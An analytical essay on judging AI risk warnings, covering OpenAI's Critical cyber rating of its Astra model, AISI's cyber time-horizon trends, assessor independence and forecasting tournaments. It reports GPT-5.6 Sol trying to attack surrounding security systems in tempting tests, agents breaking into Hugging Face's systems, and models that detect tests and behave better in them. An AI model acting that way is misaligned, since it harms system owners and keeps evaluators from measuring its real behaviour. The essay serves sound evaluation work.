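An evaluation of a warning should also include the drawbacks of acting on it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it says the new checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. But it links a two-week pause in some of its training to a separate incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Attributing that whole pause to the warning about Astra would overstate the disruption the warning caused.

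One decision is weak evidence of whether a company's rule is good. An evaluator could ask outsiders to read the evidence as it stood on 7 August and write down their own probability without knowing the later verdict. She could also keep a record of every "cannot rule out" warning. The company would probably be waiting too long to warn if later tests confirmed nearly all of them, but if later tests never confirmed any, she should ask whether the warnings were informative.

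### When a trend breaks

Measured trends can give earlier warning than tests of a single model. AISI estimates how long human experts would need for the cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, a time horizon like METR's. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

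Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI also warns readers not to treat its fitted curve as a prediction, so it did not make a failed forecast. But anyone who used the 8-month figure to plan defences was treating it as a forecast, and that forecast failed.

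It is fairly certain that these models beat the trend, but unclear by how much. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. A model that could complete only 80% of such tasks would still have about a 26% chance of completing all six ($0.8^6$), so the result is consistent with a wide range of horizons. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can say little about performance on longer ones.

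AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps models comparable over time but understates what a better-funded attacker could get from them. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The older estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, since leaving out any one model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

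None of this measures the Critical threshold directly. The tasks cover only some of the skills needed for an attack. AISI's two larger simulations model small company networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with access. Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These results are signs of growing danger, but OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns well-protected systems.

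### Who makes the assessment

OpenAI issued both the warning about Astra and the verdict that confirmed it 25 days later. OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

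This is serious evidence, but someone still had to decide that it met the definition. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and no human intervention, while the announcement's examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. An outsider who read the definition strictly could accept every published result and still conclude that the threshold had not yet been reached.

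Developers have advantages as assessors because they can test a model before release, without safeguards and with as much computing power as they want. But their incentives are mixed, since a lower rating lets them release a model sooner and a higher one can serve as advertising. In this case, advertising alone is a less convincing explanation for the higher rating because it delayed parts of OpenAI's release.

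Outside assessors are not always fully independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main outcome before the participants began. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so up to two-thirds of its money could come from companies whose models it may have to assess. It would help more for assessors to publish their methods and decide in advance which outcomes to measure than to promise independence.

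Two assessors may also disagree because they tested different things. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which did better and completed a simulation that no model had completed before. Both results were right for the version tested. An evaluator who compares a developer's verdict with an outside assessor's should check the version, the safeguards and the computing budget before calling either wrong.

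Changing the assessor does not help if the model can detect tests, because it might hide an ability or behave better in them than in ordinary use. Suppose a model would break a rule in 20% of real cases, but detects three-quarters of the tests and never breaks the rule in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 5%, and more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in their estimate. Developers and outsiders who use similar tests will agree on the same wrong figure.

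OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, and that Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but it would also score zero if it had learned to recognise such tests, so evaluators need other evidence to tell which explanation is right. Positive results about ability deserve more trust than negative ones, because a model cannot fake the discovery of an exploitable flaw unless it already knew the answer.

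### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust?

Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked by testing a capability or waiting for the outcome. One hope is that people who forecast the next few years well will also be right about the long run. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on this. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025.

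Everyone underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two main groups had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
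| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the evaluator instead treats them as one surprise and compares the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the experts lead by only about 2.5 to 1.

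The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also forecast a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than the superforecasters did, and the price stayed above both forecasts. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

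Neither group's individual forecasters beat the persistence baseline or a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the persistence baseline, but it did not beat the trend extension.

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Forecasts of the laboratory trial showed a similar result. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and both figures are small relative to the spread of opinion among forecasters.

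The tournament's results give no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried, even if one assumes that skill at forecasting the next three years carries over to the next eighty. The tournament did not test that assumption. Without it, even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2100. The results are therefore not evidence that the two groups are equally likely to be right.

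Better-chosen questions might do more to narrow disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, a difference of about 200-fold in odds. The surprise about AI benchmarks favoured one side by 2.5 to 1. Closing the gap would take evidence of that strength from about six independent sources, and six would be enough only if the evidence bore as strongly on catastrophe as on progress.

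More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Like the question about the expert panel's vote on AGI, it will resolve according to a judgment, in this case one person's.
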